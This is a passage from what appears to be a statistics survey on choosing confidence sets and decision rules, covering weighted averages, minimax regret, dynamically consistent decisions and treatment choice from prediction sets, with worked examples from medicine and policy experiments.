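The choice among splits depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the analyst considers only two cases: option 1 is far ahead, which has weight w, or option 2 is far ahead, which has weight 1 − w. The guaranteed value then falls short of the better option's value by an average of about wm1 + (1 − w)m2, where m1 and m2 are the margins. Minimising this average subject to Φ(m1)Φ(m2/3) = 0.95 gives exactly one split for each w between 0 and 1.

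| Weight on option 1 being far ahead | Margin for option 1 | Margin for option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 5.28 |
| 0.75 | 1.955 | 5.864 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 6.86 |

The proportional-margin rule is the best split for an analyst who thinks option 1 is three times as likely as option 2 to be far ahead. The equal-margin rule is the best split only if the weight on option 2 is more than 17,000 times the weight on option 1, so an analyst who adopts it because it seems neutral is in effect making an extreme assumption.

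Pratt's interval minimises the same kind of average, with expected length averaged over a normal prior. An analyst can also put all the weight on one possible truth. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* does this for an unknown regression function by inverting the tests that are most powerful against one chosen function.

The analyst may not need a full set of weights. If the penalty depends only on the certificate, the weighted average depends on π only through the overall distribution of the data that π implies. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, argue that people often find this distribution easier to specify than the weights. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may have no prior over all the ways people could respond, but may know from past studies what results to expect.

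### Averaging over cases

In prediction problems, the weights can come from past cases. Kiyani and colleagues maximise the guaranteed benefit averaged over the population of patients and derive the form of the optimal prediction sets.

First, consider a patient with features x, and fix a coverage probability t. Let b(x, t) be the highest benefit that any treatment can guarantee this patient with probability t. The best prediction set contains every diagnosis for which the treatment achieving this guarantee has a benefit of at least b(x, t).

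The second step divides the coverage among patients. It chooses t(x) to maximise the average of b(X, t(X)), subject to an average coverage of at least 1 − α. Their Theorem 3.2 states that there is a single number β, the same for every patient, such that the optimal t(x) maximises

b(x, t) + βt.

We can think of β as the value placed on extra coverage. The theorem assumes that the features have a continuous distribution. In its simplest form, it also assumes that each patient's maximum is at a single t.

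For example, suppose half the patients have three possible diagnoses with probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, as in the earlier example, and the other half have clearer symptoms, with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. Treatment A has benefits of 10, 8 and 0 for these diagnoses, and treatment B always has a benefit of 7. If every patient needs at least 95% coverage, the doctor uses A for everyone and guarantees a benefit of 8.

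If coverage only has to average 95%, any β between 25 and 30 gives the optimal solution. The doctor gives the first group B, which guarantees 7 with certainty, and the second group A, which guarantees 10 with probability 90%. The average guarantee rises to 8.5, but patients with clear symptoms now have a guarantee that fails 10% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues can also require 95% coverage within chosen groups of patients.

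In practice, the doctor does not know these probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues use a predictive model's estimates instead and choose β from past cases. If the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the coverage holds even if the model is poor, though the guarantees are then less favourable. An analyst estimating a parameter has no such record, because nobody observes the true θ, so the weights remain a judgement.

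A different objective can select different actions and sets. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* minimises the highest expected loss that is consistent with the set's coverage. For an action a and a set S, this is

ℓ_in(a) + α · max(0, ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a)),

where ℓ_in(a) and ℓ_out(a) are the action's worst losses inside and outside S.

Let the loss be 10 minus the benefit, and let S contain the first two diagnoses. Treatment A then scores 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4 and treatment B scores 3, so the doctor still chooses A. If A were dangerous for patients with the third diagnosis, with a loss of 100, its score would be 6.9 and the doctor would choose B. A doctor who considered only the worst case inside S would choose A however dangerous it was for those patients.

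### Restricting the class of rules

Instead of weighting the possible truths, the analyst can require a property and choose the best rule that has it. For a single normal estimate, one such property is invariance: adding a constant to the observation moves the confidence set by the same constant. The usual interval, Y ± 1.96, is the unique shortest 95% set with this property. Pratt's interval lacks it because that interval depends on how far Y is from the prior mean. Invariance therefore assumes that the analyst has no information about where θ is likely to be.

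Invariance does not select a rule in the two-option example. Adding a constant to both estimates raises the guaranteed value of every split by that constant, so every split is invariant. If the standard errors were equal, the analyst could also require that swapping the options' labels makes no difference, which would leave only the split with α1 = α2. But the standard errors are 1 and 3, so the options are not interchangeable.

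Requiring unbiasedness also makes the usual interval best for a single normal mean, but the requirement is too strict when there are two options. A natural version requires the guaranteed value to exceed t in at least 5% of samples whenever some option is worth more than t, and only rules that ignore the data satisfy it.

To see why, let p be the probability that the guaranteed value exceeds t. Validity requires p to be at most 5% when neither option is worth more than t, and unbiasedness requires p to be at least 5% otherwise. Suppose θ1 rises past t. If θ2 is below t, p goes from at most 5% to at least 5%, so it equals 5% when θ1 equals t. If θ2 is above t, p is at least 5% throughout.

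In the normal model, p is an analytic function, so if p or one of its derivatives is constant on part of a line, it is constant on the whole line. So p is 5% at θ1 = t for every θ2. When θ2 is above t, p cannot fall below 5% on either side of θ1 = t, so its slope in θ1 is zero there, and therefore zero at θ1 = t for every θ2. When θ2 is below t, p goes from at most 5% to at least 5% as θ1 crosses t, so the second derivative is zero too. Alternating between the two cases shows that every derivative in θ1 is zero at θ1 = t, so p is 5% for all values of θ1 and θ2.

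### Minimising the worst case

The analyst can avoid weights by comparing the rules' worst-case performance. *Minimax expected measure confidence sets for restricted location parameters* (Evans, Hansen and Stark, 2005) looks for the set with the smallest maximum expected size among all sets with coverage of at least 1 − α. The paper gives explicit solutions for several models, including a normal mean within known limits.

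Suppose θ lies between −3 and 3 and the standard error is 1. The Pratt set that minimizes expected length at θ = 0, cut off at these limits, has an expected length of 3.25 at θ = 0 and less at every other θ. No 95% set has a lower expected length at θ = 0, so none has a lower maximum expected length, and any 95% set with the same maximum must agree with this one on almost every dataset. The usual interval, cut off at the same limits, has a maximum of 3.77.

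The minimax set has a lower maximum expected length than the usual interval, but a greater expected length at some values of θ. If θ = 3, its expected length is 3.02, compared with 1.96 for the usual interval. The minimax set also depends on the limits on θ. If θ can be any real number, the usual interval has the smallest maximum expected length.

Protecting against the worst case works badly when low values reflect bad circumstances rather than bad decisions. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that a policymaker who maximises the lowest possible expected welfare will typically keep the status quo regardless of the data. Many researchers therefore minimise the largest expected regret instead.

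Minimax regret may not select a single rule either. In the neighbouring-country example with Y ~ N(μ, 1), suppose the effect θ at home can differ from μ by up to 2. If μ = 0, θ could be 2 or −2, and the data have the same distribution in both cases. A rule that treats an average share s of the population then has expected regret 2(1 − s) if θ = 2 and 2s if θ = −2, so its largest expected regret is at least 1.

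Montiel Olea and colleagues give two rules that achieve this minimum:

- The linear rule treats nobody if Y is below −1.88 and everybody if Y is above 1.88. In between, the share rises in a straight line.
- The smooth rule treats a share Φ(Y/1.24), which is always strictly between 0 and 1.

If Y = 2, the linear rule treats everyone and the smooth rule treats about 95%. Any weighted average of the two rules also minimizes maximum regret, so there are infinitely many solutions. If θ and μ could differ by less than about 1.25, the only solution would be to treat everyone when Y is positive and nobody otherwise. Here that simple rule has a maximum regret of about 1.05, so the policymaker can avoid treating only part of the population by accepting about 0.05 more maximum regret.

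To choose among the solutions, Montiel Olea and colleagues add a second criterion, that a rule should treat only part of the population on as few datasets as possible. The linear rule is the unique solution among rules whose treated share rises with the data in a symmetric, S-shaped way. This restriction is needed because a policymaker could otherwise use an irrelevant feature of the data, such as a distant decimal place of Y, to imitate a random draw and always treat everyone or no one.

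The second criterion assumes that the policymaker dislikes partial treatment but not enough to accept any increase in the largest regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare this ordering to the usual practice in hypothesis testing, where statisticians first control the error rate and then maximise power.

### Rules that users will still follow after seeing the data

A rule that is optimal before the data arrive may lead to a decision that nobody would make after seeing them. Lim and Park call a criterion dynamically consistent if the user still wants to follow the chosen rule after seeing the data.

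In one of their examples, 550 of 1,000 people succeed under the old treatment and 99 of 100 succeed under the new one. The minimax-regret rule for a trial that assigns treatments by coin toss compares

100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49 with 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50,

and recommends the old treatment. The rule is optimal for someone who is certain that the two success rates differ by about 0.023, although the data suggest a difference of 0.44.

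Coin tosses would almost never split 1,100 people so unevenly, but Lim and Park find milder cases in an experiment in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered all the men a chance to sign up their wives for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up their wives, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. A one-sided test favours giving the information at the 5% level, but the minimax-regret rule leads to withholding it. The test and the rule disagree in this way in 18 subgroups, 16 of them only at the 10% level. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, because Lim and Park examined many overlapping subgroups.

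The as-if rule that minimises regret over a symmetric confidence interval provides the information in all 18. Lim and Park show that as-if decisions are dynamically consistent in general, because the user chooses the best action for the confidence set that the data produce. Dynamic consistency is a reason to prefer as-if decisions to minimax-regret rules, but it does not help to choose the confidence set. In the two-option example, the equal-margin and proportional-margin rules both satisfy it.

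### Publishing the confidence set

As Andrews and Chen suggest, the analyst can leave part of the choice to users by publishing a confidence set, from which each user derives a certificate for their own loss. All these certificates are correct whenever the set contains the true value. A user can therefore compute as many as they like from one set and keep the tightest. Choosing the tightest certificate from several sets in this way would be invalid.

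The analyst still has to decide which set to publish, and a set that suits one user may be useless to another. Suppose Y = 2 estimates a programme's benefit with a standard error of 1. The one-sided set contains every value above 0.355, so a user deciding whether to enrol everyone can guarantee a benefit of 0.355. But a user who wants to estimate the benefit cannot put any limit on the error from this set. With the usual interval, from 0.04 to 3.96, the second user can guarantee an error of at most 1.96, but the first can guarantee a benefit of only 0.04.

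The analyst could publish a 95% lower bound and a 95% upper bound separately. Users who need only one of them, and know which before seeing the data, get the full benefit of a one-sided bound. Users who need both have an interval with only 90% coverage.

Prediction sets designed for a particular decision are even less suitable for general use. Simeone shows that the optimal set for a cautious user depends on the user's benefit from each action as well as on the outcome probabilities. In the example with two groups of patients, the set for a patient with clear symptoms contains only the most likely diagnosis, because the doctor can accept a 10% risk for a guarantee of 10. A hospital that used these sets to plan its stock of medicines would miss the other two diagnoses for every such patient.
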